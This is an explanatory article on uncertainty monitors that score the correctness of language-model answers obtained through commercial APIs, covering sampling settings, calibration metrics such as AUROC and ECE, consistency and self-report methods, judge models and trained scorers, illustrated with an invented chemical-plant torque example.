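# Uncertainty Monitors for Language Models Used Through an API

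## What an uncertainty monitor is and what an API lets it see

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, predicting each one from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. Most companies that use such a model do not run it on their own machines. Their software sends a question to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API) and gets back little more than text. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as fluently as the right ones. An uncertainty monitor is a component outside the model that scores each answer while the system runs and triggers an action when the score is low.

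In an invented example, maintenance staff at a chemical plant put questions to an assistant built on a commercial API. The assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. One morning a technician asks for the tightening torque of the coupling bolts on a feed pump. The plant's software sends the question to the API with some pages of the manual and receives the answer "85 newton metres". Before the technician sees it, the software passes the question and the answer to the monitor, which returns a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. The score is 0.58. The plant holds any answer that scores below its threshold of 0.80, so the software sends this one to a maintenance engineer, who looks up the bolt and finds that the figure should be 65. The monitor marked the answer as doubtful without having the right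 torque. If the score had been 0.93, the technician would have read 85 and started tightening the bolts.

Unlike an uncertainty monitor, a content filter looks for forbidden material such as threats or personal data, so it would pass an answer that gives the wrong torque value. A check against source documents tests whether an answer agrees with the text supplied to the model, so it would pass a figure copied from an outdated manual.

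### Levels of access

A monitor can measure only the parts of a model's computation that its operator can access. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of numbers set during training (the weights). Each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers (the hidden states). The last layer produces a raw value, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

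Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own hardware, record every number it computes, and retrain it to estimate its own accuracy better. A probe needs only the hidden states, which are intermediate numbers in the model's computation. It is a small classifier that takes them as input and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Companies that buy answers through a commercial API normally get neither the weights nor the hidden states.

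Log-probabilities are the next thing down. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced, and some APIs return them with the text. Added up, they give the log-probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x*:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the torque answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.99 and 0.98. Their product is 0.68, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first token, the number. These probabilities arrive with the answer, so the monitor needs no second request. However, they measure how likely a particular wording is, which is less informative than how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "85 newton metres" and "85 Nm" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. A long answer also tends to get a lower product than a short one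 because it has more probabilities to multiply, and averaging over the tokens only partly corrects this.

With black-box access, the operator can send inputs and read the output text, but cannot see the model's weights, hidden states or token probabilities. The monitor can use only the question, the answer and the responses to any further requests. It can resend the question and compare the answers, prompt a model to rate the answer, or pass the text to a separate scorer trained on past mistakes.

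### Temperature

Most monitors that ask a question several times depend on the random draw at each token, and temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the torque figures 85, 95 and 65 probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits produce probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 2, they produce 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy sampling.

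Two related settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top_k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top_p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen value. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top_p of 0.5, only the first two can be sampled. On a self-hosted server, the operator controls all of these settings. The software documented by Modular, for instance, accepts a temperature, a top_k and a seed, the number that starts the random generator.

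### What current APIs return

The two companies whose current documentation is clear on this point have both blocked most of these controls on their strongest models. Before answering, those models write out a long text that the companies call "reasoning" or "thinking" and do not show customers in full.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top_p and the log-probability options from a request whenever reasoning effort is set to anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so developers can still use these options with them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", and the 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out custom temperature and log-probabilities for Astra.

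GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, no longer has this exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top_p, logprobs and top_logprobs as unconditionally unsupported on both models in the family, and customers who used to run with reasoning off have to move to "low".

The pattern predates GPT-6. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted the API error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and noted that GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs. Under *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user posted a table showing that GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top_p with reasoning off.

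The plant could get log-probabilities from OpenAI by choosing an older or smaller model and switching off the reasoning. That seems worse wherever reasoning prevents many errors, since the plant would be accepting more wrong answers in order to detect them better. It could also keep the stronger model for answers and take log-probabilities from a smaller one that judges them, but those would describe the smaller model's predictions. It also isn't clear how much the stronger model's log-probabilities would help. By the time a reasoning model writes "85" in its answer, it has probably already written 85 in its hidden reasoning, so the final token may get a probability close to 1 even if that reasoning was unreliable.

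Anthropic began restricting sampling with Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value, according to the 28 May entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume work and so a natural candidate for the plant, can return the same error. Requests to Claude Fable 5.2 should omit all three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Some values trigger an error, and thinking is always on.

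AWS's page on an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5*, shows most clearly how little room this leaves. AWS is Amazon's cloud business and resells access to the model. For that model, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top_p must be at least 0.99 and below 1.0 or unset, and top_k is unavailable. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be an exception, since Anthropic was still describing requests to it with non-default values in November.

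Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface, does not list log-probabilities among the request options. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it also stated that the API never returns the raw chain of thought, though customers can ask for a summary. The API does report how many of the billed output tokens the model used for thinking. A monitor could use that count as a clue, since hard questions may take longer, but the plant would have to test this assumption on its own labelled set (questions and answers from the intended use, marked right or wrong).

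It is less clear which settings Google's Gemini 4 accepts. Google Cloud describes temperature and top_p as ordinary settings but adds that the available parameters may differ by model. A team planning to build on Gemini 4 should first check that each setting takes effect, because a request can succeed even when a setting is ignored. For example, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, drops temperature, top_p and top_k from requests to Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. A monitor written to collect one answer at temperature 0 and ten varied ones at temperature 1 would run there without an error but collect all eleven at the same temperature.

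A monitor can still ask the same question repeatedly, because answers vary at the default setting, but the operator cannot choose how much they vary. In the torque example, about seven answers in ten would agree on 85 at a temperature of 1, nine at 0.5 and five at 2. A consistency score is a confidence score based on how far several answers agree in meaning, so it depends on the temperature that produced them. A threshold tuned at one temperature therefore does not carry over to another.

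The loss hurts most when the model leans heavily towards a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the wrong figure a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.02. Ten answers at a temperature of 1 contain at least one dissenting figure only 18% of the time. At 2 the probabilities become 0.875 and 0.125, and the chance of seeing some dissent rises to 74%. Heat also adds noise to answers the model had right, so a higher temperature is no free gain, but an operator who controls the setting can look for the best compromise. (Real reasoning models complicate the arithmetic, because the randomness acts on every token of the hidden working as well as on the figure at the end.)

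Temperature 0 was also useful because it let the operator release the model's most probable continuation and use the varied answers only to test it. When the temperature is fixed at 1, the released answer is itself a random draw, and three technicians in ten would get a torque other than 85.

### Ranking and calibration

However the score is produced, the plant needs to check its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed accuracy: of all the answers that score about 0.9, about 90% should be right. A plant needs only discrimination if it sends its lowest-scoring tenth of answers to an engineer, but it needs both if it multiplies the chance of error by the cost of a ruined pump.

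A monitor might score ten answers 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, with the top six right and the bottom four wrong. The ranking is perfect, since a threshold between 0.94 and 0.93 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. But the scores average 0.945 while only 60% of the answers are right, so an engineer who read the seventh answer's score of 0.93 as a 93% chance of being correct would be badly misled.

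The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The area has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For *n*<sub>R</sub> right answers and *n*<sub>W</sub> wrong ones,

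$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

where *s* is the score and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, all in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the wrong answer at 0.93 had scored 0.975 instead, it would have outranked four right answers and the AUROC would have dropped to 20/24, or 0.83.

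Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between scores and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the *N* answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers *n<sub>b</sub>* in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}(b) - \text{average score}(b) \right|$$

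All ten answers fall in the top bin, so the ECE is 0.945 − 0.60 = 0.345. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each score and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both bad ranking and bad calibration raise it. Here are the three measures for the original scores and for two alternatives on the same ten answers. One alternative gives every answer 0.60, and the other stretches the original scores evenly to run from 1 down to 0.

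| Score | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.99 down to 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.345 | 0.336 |
| Constant 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| Stretched, 1 down to 0 | 1.00 | 0.233 | 0.085 |

The constant score has a better ECE and Brier score than the original, but it is useless for deciding which answers to hold. Stretching cuts the Brier score by three quarters and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than a bad ranking, because an operator with enough labelled answers can remap the scores, but no remapping that keeps the order can improve the ranking. ECE also depends on the number of bins. The stretched scores have an ECE of 0.233 with ten bins, where each answer falls in its own bin, but would have an ECE of 0.10 with a single bin. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators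 used the same bins and a similar number of answers.

At the plant, where 95% of answers are right, a monitor that returned 0.95 for every question would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.0475. Both would look excellent on a supplier's data sheet. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and with the threshold at 0.80 it would release all 500 wrong answers every day.

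## Scores from repeated answers, self-reports and judges

An operator can compute a confidence score without training anything, by comparing repeated answers, prompting the model for a confidence rating, or having a different model check the answer.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 such methods on the same questions. The comparison is unusually broad, though none of the four models tested is near the frontier of late 2026. They are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, which are small open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang drew 500 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage) call for free-form answers, while TruthfulQA offers multiple-choice questions built around common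 misconceptions. Methods that rely on repeated answers used five per question, sampled at a temperature of 1.

### Repeated answers

When asked the same question repeatedly, a model tends to vary its answers more if it is guessing than if it has a firm basis for them. To measure this variation, the software has to decide when two answers agree. Matching strings works only where answers have a fixed form, such as a multiple-choice letter, because it would count "85 newton metres" and "85 Nm" as a disagreement.

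Most methods compare the answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The operator can run this model locally and needs only the text of the answers from the API.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed, has four steps:

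1. The software sends the question several times and collects the answers.
2. The NLI model compares the answers in pairs, in both directions.
3. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
4. The software computes the entropy of the groups, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*:

$$SE = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose the plant asks about the coupling bolts five times and gets 85, 85, 85, 95 and 65. The groups have 3, 1 and 1 members, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats. It would be 0 if all five agreed and log 5 = 1.61 if all five differed. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, turn this into a confidence score by dividing by the maximum and subtracting from 1:

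$$1 - \frac{SE}{\log 5} = 1 - \frac{0.95}{1.61} = 0.41$$

The formula does not measure accuracy, so the score of 0.41 does not mean a 41% chance of being right. Five answers also allow only seven possible scores, because there are only seven possible combinations of group sizes. Full agreement gives 1.00 and a split of four against one gives 0.69, so with its threshold at 0.80, the plant would hold every question on which even one answer differed.

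Semantic entropy also gives one score to the whole question, so the score is 0.41 whether the software releases 85 or 95. Wang and Zhang avoided this problem by generating the answer they graded at a temperature of 0.1 and using the five varied answers only to score it. The strongest current models no longer allow that temperature setting, so the plant should release an answer from the largest group.

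SelfCheckGPT uses the same NLI model but scores a specific answer. It splits that answer into sentences and averages the probability that each of the *M* other answers *y<sub>i</sub>* contradicts a given sentence *o*:

$$U(o) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o)$$

Suppose the NLI model gives a contradiction probability of 0.02 when two torque figures match and 0.97 when they differ. If the plant releases one of the 85s, comparing it with the other four answers gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.97 and 0.97. The average is 0.495, and subtracting it from 1 leaves a confidence of about 0.51. If the plant releases 95, all four other answers differ from it and the confidence falls to 0.03.

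The graph-degree score treats the answers as points and joins each pair with a line. The weight *s<sub>ij</sub>* of the line is the NLI model's entailment probability, averaged over both directions. An answer's degree is the sum of its weights, and the uncertainty is 1 minus the average weight over all *M*² pairings, including each answer with itself:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij}$$

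With weights of 1 or 0, the five torque answers have 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 agreeing pairings out of 25, which gives a confidence of 0.44, close to the 0.41 from semantic entropy. The two scores diverge when answers partly agree. For example, "between 80 and 90 Nm" partly supports 85. The graph can give the line between these two answers a weight of 0.5, but semantic entropy has to place the range either inside or outside the group of 85 Nm answers.

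Comparing answers by their embeddings is cheaper. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the software measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This is risky for the plant because "Tighten to 85 Nm" and "Tighten to 95 Nm" are nearly the same sentence. Wang and Zhang make the same point about names, dates and quantities. In their test, SelfCheckGPT and the graph-degree score reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on the free-form questions, compared with about 0.77 for two scores that rely on embeddings. The gap might be wider on questions with only numerical answers.

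The software can reword a question instead of repeating it word for word. In a method called SPUQ, a model rewrites the question several ways. The software then averages the similarity between the original answer and the new ones, giving more weight to the rewordings closest to the original question. If the answer changes from 85 to 95 when "tightening torque" becomes "torque setting", it depended on the phrasing, which identical requests might never reveal. Rewording also adds some variation where the API fixes the temperature. On GPT-5-mini, SPUQ averaged 0.77 and semantic entropy 0.72, and none of the other nine repeated-answer scores did better than SPUQ. But a careless rewrite can change the question. If "coupling bolts" becomes "flange bolts", a different torque may be correct.

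Answers can also disagree because the question is vague. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many people sit on a criminal jury. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction, but a consistency score would mark each as doubtful. The same would happen at the plant if the pump had two couplings with different bolts. Holding the answer may still be sensible there, but the technician needs to ask a clearer question more than they need an engineer to check the answer.

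### Self-reported confidence

The software can also add a line to the prompt that asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The model might then reply "85 newton metres, confidence 0.9". It generates the 0.9 in the same way as the rest of the text, so the number need not match its accuracy and is often far too high. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got 26% of its answers right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64, so its average stated confidence was probably around 0.9.

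Asking for several candidate answers improves the confidence scores. Wang and Zhang tested a prompt that requests two answers, each with a probability, and a stricter one that adds "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For the bolts, the model might return 0.55 for 85, 0.25 for 95, 0.10 for 65 and 0.10 for none of the above, so its confidence in 85 is 0.55. The model has to list alternatives to its top answer and give them some of the probability. With a single request per question, the average AUROC rose from 0.72 for one number to 0.75 for two candidates and 0.77 for the full distribution. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.14, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

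Hedging words are the weakest form of self-report. The software looks for phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure" and converts them to numbers with a fixed table. The average AUROC was 0.70. A model's hedges depend partly on the style it learned in training. Because the table is small, many answers also get the same score.

Repeating the self-report makes it much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The software collects five answers with their ratings, groups the answers by meaning and averages the ratings within each group. This raised the average AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the prompt. It didn't always improve calibration. On CoQA, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, averaging raised the ECE of the single-number prompt from 0.01 to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suspect that a few inconsistent answers lowered scores that should have stayed high.

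### Judges and other models

A judge is a model that receives the question and a finished answer and assesses whether the answer is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan allow it only three replies: "Correct" (scored 1), "Incorrect" (0) and "I am not sure" (0.5). The judge can be the answering model in a fresh conversation or a different model.

Judges have done badly in several tests. On arithmetic word problems answered by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old Google model, Bouchard and Chauhan's best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, while semantic entropy reached 0.88. That judge could give only three scores, which limits how finely it can rank answers, and newer judges may be better. But in *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini used a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and still had an AUROC of only 0.53. It judged 1,953 answers that seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to difficult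 questions. The judge saw at most the first 800 characters of each answer, which may have hidden some mistakes. It was also weaker than many of the models it judged, and a question too hard for Claude Fable 5 is probably too hard for GPT-5-mini to check.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models rate answers after a second pass over the whole chain of reasoning. When the prompt told the judge to verify the steps, AUROC was 0.74 in mathematics, 0.76 in science and 0.71 in the humanities. Asking only for a confidence number, without the second pass, gave 0.73, 0.77 and 0.70. The second pass made almost no difference, and customers of commercial APIs usually can't supply the full reasoning it requires.

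The software can also ask a second model the original question and compare the two answers. Models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so this can expose an error that one model repeats every time. If the second model disagreed with 60% of the plant's 500 wrong answers and 10% of its 9,500 right ones, the software would flag 300 errors and 950 correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.75. The result depends mostly on how often the two models make the same mistake, which the plant would have to measure.

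Wang and Zhang describe this approach but did not test it. They cite work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model added useful information. But the second model can't be too weak. Hayes and colleagues compared answers from their pool with five answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and got an AUROC of 0.47. This was a harsh test, because they counted only exact text matches, which would miss most agreement between long answers.

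Some methods have copies of one model play different roles and debate. One that used ten such agents averaged 0.79 in Wang and Zhang's test, and another that built a tree of arguments for and against the answer averaged 0.72. Wang and Zhang think agents with correct minority answers sometimes switched to the majority's answer. The ten-agent method did no better than the single-number self-report averaged over five answers, which reached 0.81.

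### Combining signals

A model can give low ratings to consistent answers and high ratings to answers that keep changing, so some scores combine the two measures. BSDetector, one of the simplest, adds 70% of a consistency score to 30% of a self-judgement in the three-reply format. Its average AUROC was 0.78, no better than SelfCheckGPT alone.

DiNCo corrects the model's self-reported confidence, then averages it with a consistency score. Suppose the model rates the answer 85 at 0.9, but also rates 95 at 0.8 and 65 at 0.3. Only one of these answers can be correct, yet the ratings add up to 2.0. Dividing by that total lowers the rating for 85 to 0.45. The full method also gives less weight to alternatives that overlap or do not really conflict. DiNCo reached 0.82.

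SteerConf asks the same question under several instructions, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average confidence rating by a measure of how consistent the ratings were and by the share of answers that agreed. The resulting scores had the best average AUROC on free-form questions, 0.83, but they can be very inaccurate as probabilities. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time but had an ECE of 0.44, apparently because it followed the cautious instructions too literally.

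An operator with a labelled set can tune how the scores are combined. Bouchard and Chauhan, of the US health company CVS Health, compute several scores for each answer and take a weighted average, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. An optimiser chooses the weights to maximise AUROC on graded answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports a larger evaluation, covering six benchmarks and four models, in which this ensemble beat the best individual score in 18 of 24 AUROC comparisons. It did so in 16 of 24 comparisons on F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms at one threshold.

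Any gain from combining scores may be small. In Bouchard and Chauhan's earlier test on Gemini 1.0 Pro, the ensemble's F1 was 0.62 on a set of school mathematics problems, where the best black-box score reached 0.58. The ensemble tied on two of the other benchmarks and did slightly worse on three. The comparison is demanding, though, because the best individual score varied by benchmark and an operator would not know in advance which one to pick. Some of the ensembles also used token probabilities, which the plant can't get from the strongest models.

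### Side by side

The table gives average AUROC in Wang and Zhang's test. The GPT-5-mini column averages that model's results on the three free-form sets.

| Method | Free-form, four models | Free-form, GPT-5-mini | Multiple choice, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.78 | 0.75 | – |
| Graph degree | 0.78 | 0.75 | – |
| Rewording (SPUQ) | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |
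| One self-report, single number | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| One self-report, two candidates | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One self-report, full distribution | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Two candidates, averaged over five answers | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Full distribution, averaged over five answers | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Of the models tested, GPT-5-mini is the most like one a company would buy through an API. Asking it once for a full distribution did better than any of the repeated-answer scores. A single request is also much cheaper, because with sampling the operator pays for several answers. If the plant could try only one method, this would be a reasonable choice.

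Repeated answers did worst on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where a model can give the same popular but false answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an even lower AUROC for semantic entropy on that benchmark, 0.58. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the repeated answers usually agreed almost completely in both cases. Two methods designed for multiple choice scored 0.86 in Wang and Zhang's test. One of them has the model argue for every option before assigning probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to a torque question, which has no list of options.

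### Hard questions

Hayes and colleagues found that scores from repeated answers barely work on hard questions. Their paper introduces a trained scorer, Pinocchio, which gave them a reason to make rival methods look weak, but they used the official implementations and drew the samples from the model under test. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model they tested, answered 700 questions ten times each and got 21% of them right. The questions included doctoral-level science, olympiad mathematics and obscure facts.

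Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than chance. Rewording reached 0.482, and the best of three graph scores reached 0.553. The highest result for any sampling method was 0.574. More samples did not help, as semantic entropy scored 0.476 with 10 answers, 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. The same software scored 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the low scores. Token probabilities would not have made the monitor useful either, since the best score computed from them was 0.521.

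Hayes and colleagues give two reasons why semantic entropy can fail. First, the language model often follows the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, so more samples only repeat the mistake. Second, the NLI model was trained on pairs of short sentences and may fail to detect that two solutions, each several paragraphs long, reach the same result, which can make right answers look inconsistent. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the language model was right 53% of the time, and semantic entropy scored only 0.404, meaning that it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

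Some of the results for single benchmarks mean very little. The model got two of 100 questions right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and three on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. An AUROC computed from two or three right answers could take almost any value by chance. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the model was right 29% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no score can reliably separate from unlucky ones.

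The weakness extends beyond one small model. Semantic entropy scored 0.558 on Granite 4.1 30B, 0.514 on Devstral 2 24B, 0.479 on a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model and 0.489 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 25.3% of its questions right. Self-reports did somewhat better, but they also scored far below their level on easier questions. On the 1,953 answers from the pool with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, a single confidence number had an AUROC of 0.61.

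### Reasoning models

Del and colleagues got much better results, also on hard questions. They tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They measured consistency by counting how many runs ended in the same final answer, regardless of the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, this method averaged 0.66 with two runs, 0.73 with five and 0.75 with eight. Semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.52.

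Both the models and the scoring differ, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, comparing only the final answers would avoid the trouble NLI models have with long texts. The plant could do this easily by telling the model to put the torque on its own line and comparing the numbers directly.

Self-reports did better than agreement in most tasks, and a combination of the two beat both. Del and colleagues averaged the share of runs that agreed with the mean rating of the agreeing runs:

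$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{agreement} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average self-report}$$

Suppose two runs both give 85 newton metres, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. Agreement is 1, the average rating is 0.85 and the score is 0.925, so the plant releases the answer. If the second run gives 95 instead, agreement drops to 0.5 and the software picks one of the two answers at random. If it picks 85, which has a rating of 0.9, the score is 0.70 and the plant holds the answer.

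| Average AUROC | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, one run | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Self-report, eight runs | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, two runs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, eight runs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The combination did better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted. On engineering questions, the closest to the plant's, the combination scored 0.865 with two runs and 0.873 with eight, so there was little reason to use more than two. Law was the weakest subject, at 0.65 with two runs.

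Longer reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on the same token budget, and agreement was clearly the weaker signal at high effort. A long chain of reasoning may already rule out the alternatives that would otherwise have appeared in separate answers. Consistency scores may therefore work less well on current frontier models, which reason at length before every answer.

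Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.4, with ten answers per question on six text datasets and twenty on a set of handwritten cheques. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 over the seven datasets. Across all the models they tested, every sample fell into one group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. The entropy for those answers is zero, which the monitor treats as full confidence.

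Part of this failure came from the grouping. The team compared answers by embeddings instead of with an NLI model, so two answers that differed in one digit could be put in the same group. On amounts read from handwritten cheques, semantic entropy scored 0.50 for GPT-5.4, but a variant that kept the degree of similarity and formed no groups scored 0.77, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping did not capture. These datasets had between 30 and 200 questions. The team also collected log-probabilities, which suggests that GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning switched off.

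Even with better grouping, a consistency score can't detect a wrong answer if the model gives exactly the same output in every run. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading test.

None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the plant has to estimate from older models. Its assistant answers questions using supplied manual pages and gets 95% of them right, which is closer to GPT-5-mini on CoQA than to any of the hard benchmarks. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, a single-number self-report had an AUROC of 0.68, repeated-answer scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.76, and a single request for a full distribution reached 0.80. But 500 questions at 95% accuracy contain only about 25 wrong answers, so the AUROC can easily be off by 0.1. The plant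 would need considerably more errors than that in its own labelled set to know which method works best.

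## Scores from a separate model trained on past mistakes

Once the plant has graded some of its assistant's answers, it can train a scorer on them. A trained scorer is a separate model that learns from answers labelled right or wrong and then predicts whether a new answer is correct. Building one takes four steps:

1. The operator collects questions from the intended use, together with the language model's answers.
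2. A person or a program compares each answer with the correct one and labels it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A training program gives the scorer each question and answer and adjusts its weights so that its output moves towards the label.
4. In operation, the software passes each new question and answer to the scorer, which returns a number between 0 and 1.

The number can serve as a probability because of the penalty that training minimises. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, where *y* is the label and *p* the scorer's output:

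$$\text{loss} = -\left[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \,\right]$$

If the scorer assigns a score of 0.9 to a torque figure, the penalty is −log 0.9 = 0.11 when the figure is right and −log 0.1 = 2.30 when it is wrong. Suppose the training set contains many answers that the scorer can't tell apart, and 70% of them are right. The average penalty is lowest when the scorer returns 0.70 for all of them, so training pushes its output towards the observed accuracy.

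A trained scorer needs only one answer from the API, so restrictions on temperature don't affect it. It can also catch a mistake that the assistant repeats in every run, if similar mistakes appeared in the training set.

### APRICOT

An earlier scorer used the answering model's hidden states, which API customers can't get. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) showed in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* that a scorer can work from the text alone. Their scorer, APRICOT, is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTaV3, a small model that reads text but does not write it. They trained a separate scorer for each answering model and dataset, using 12,000 questions from either TriviaQA or CoQA.

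A single right or wrong answer is weak evidence of how reliable a model is on that kind of question. APRICOT therefore computes an embedding for each question, groups questions with similar embeddings, and uses the share of right answers in each group as the training target for every answer in it. One group from TriviaQA had questions about how many fluid ounces there are in a pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the model got two of the three right, all three answers would receive a target of 0.67, including the wrong one.

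On answers from GPT-3.5, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on CoQA, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for the best self-reports. Training on plain right-or-wrong labels, without grouping, gave 0.65 and 0.81. Grouping therefore improved discrimination only on TriviaQA, but it lowered calibration error on both datasets. APRICOT also did fairly well when given only the question, so it had partly learned which topics GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong.

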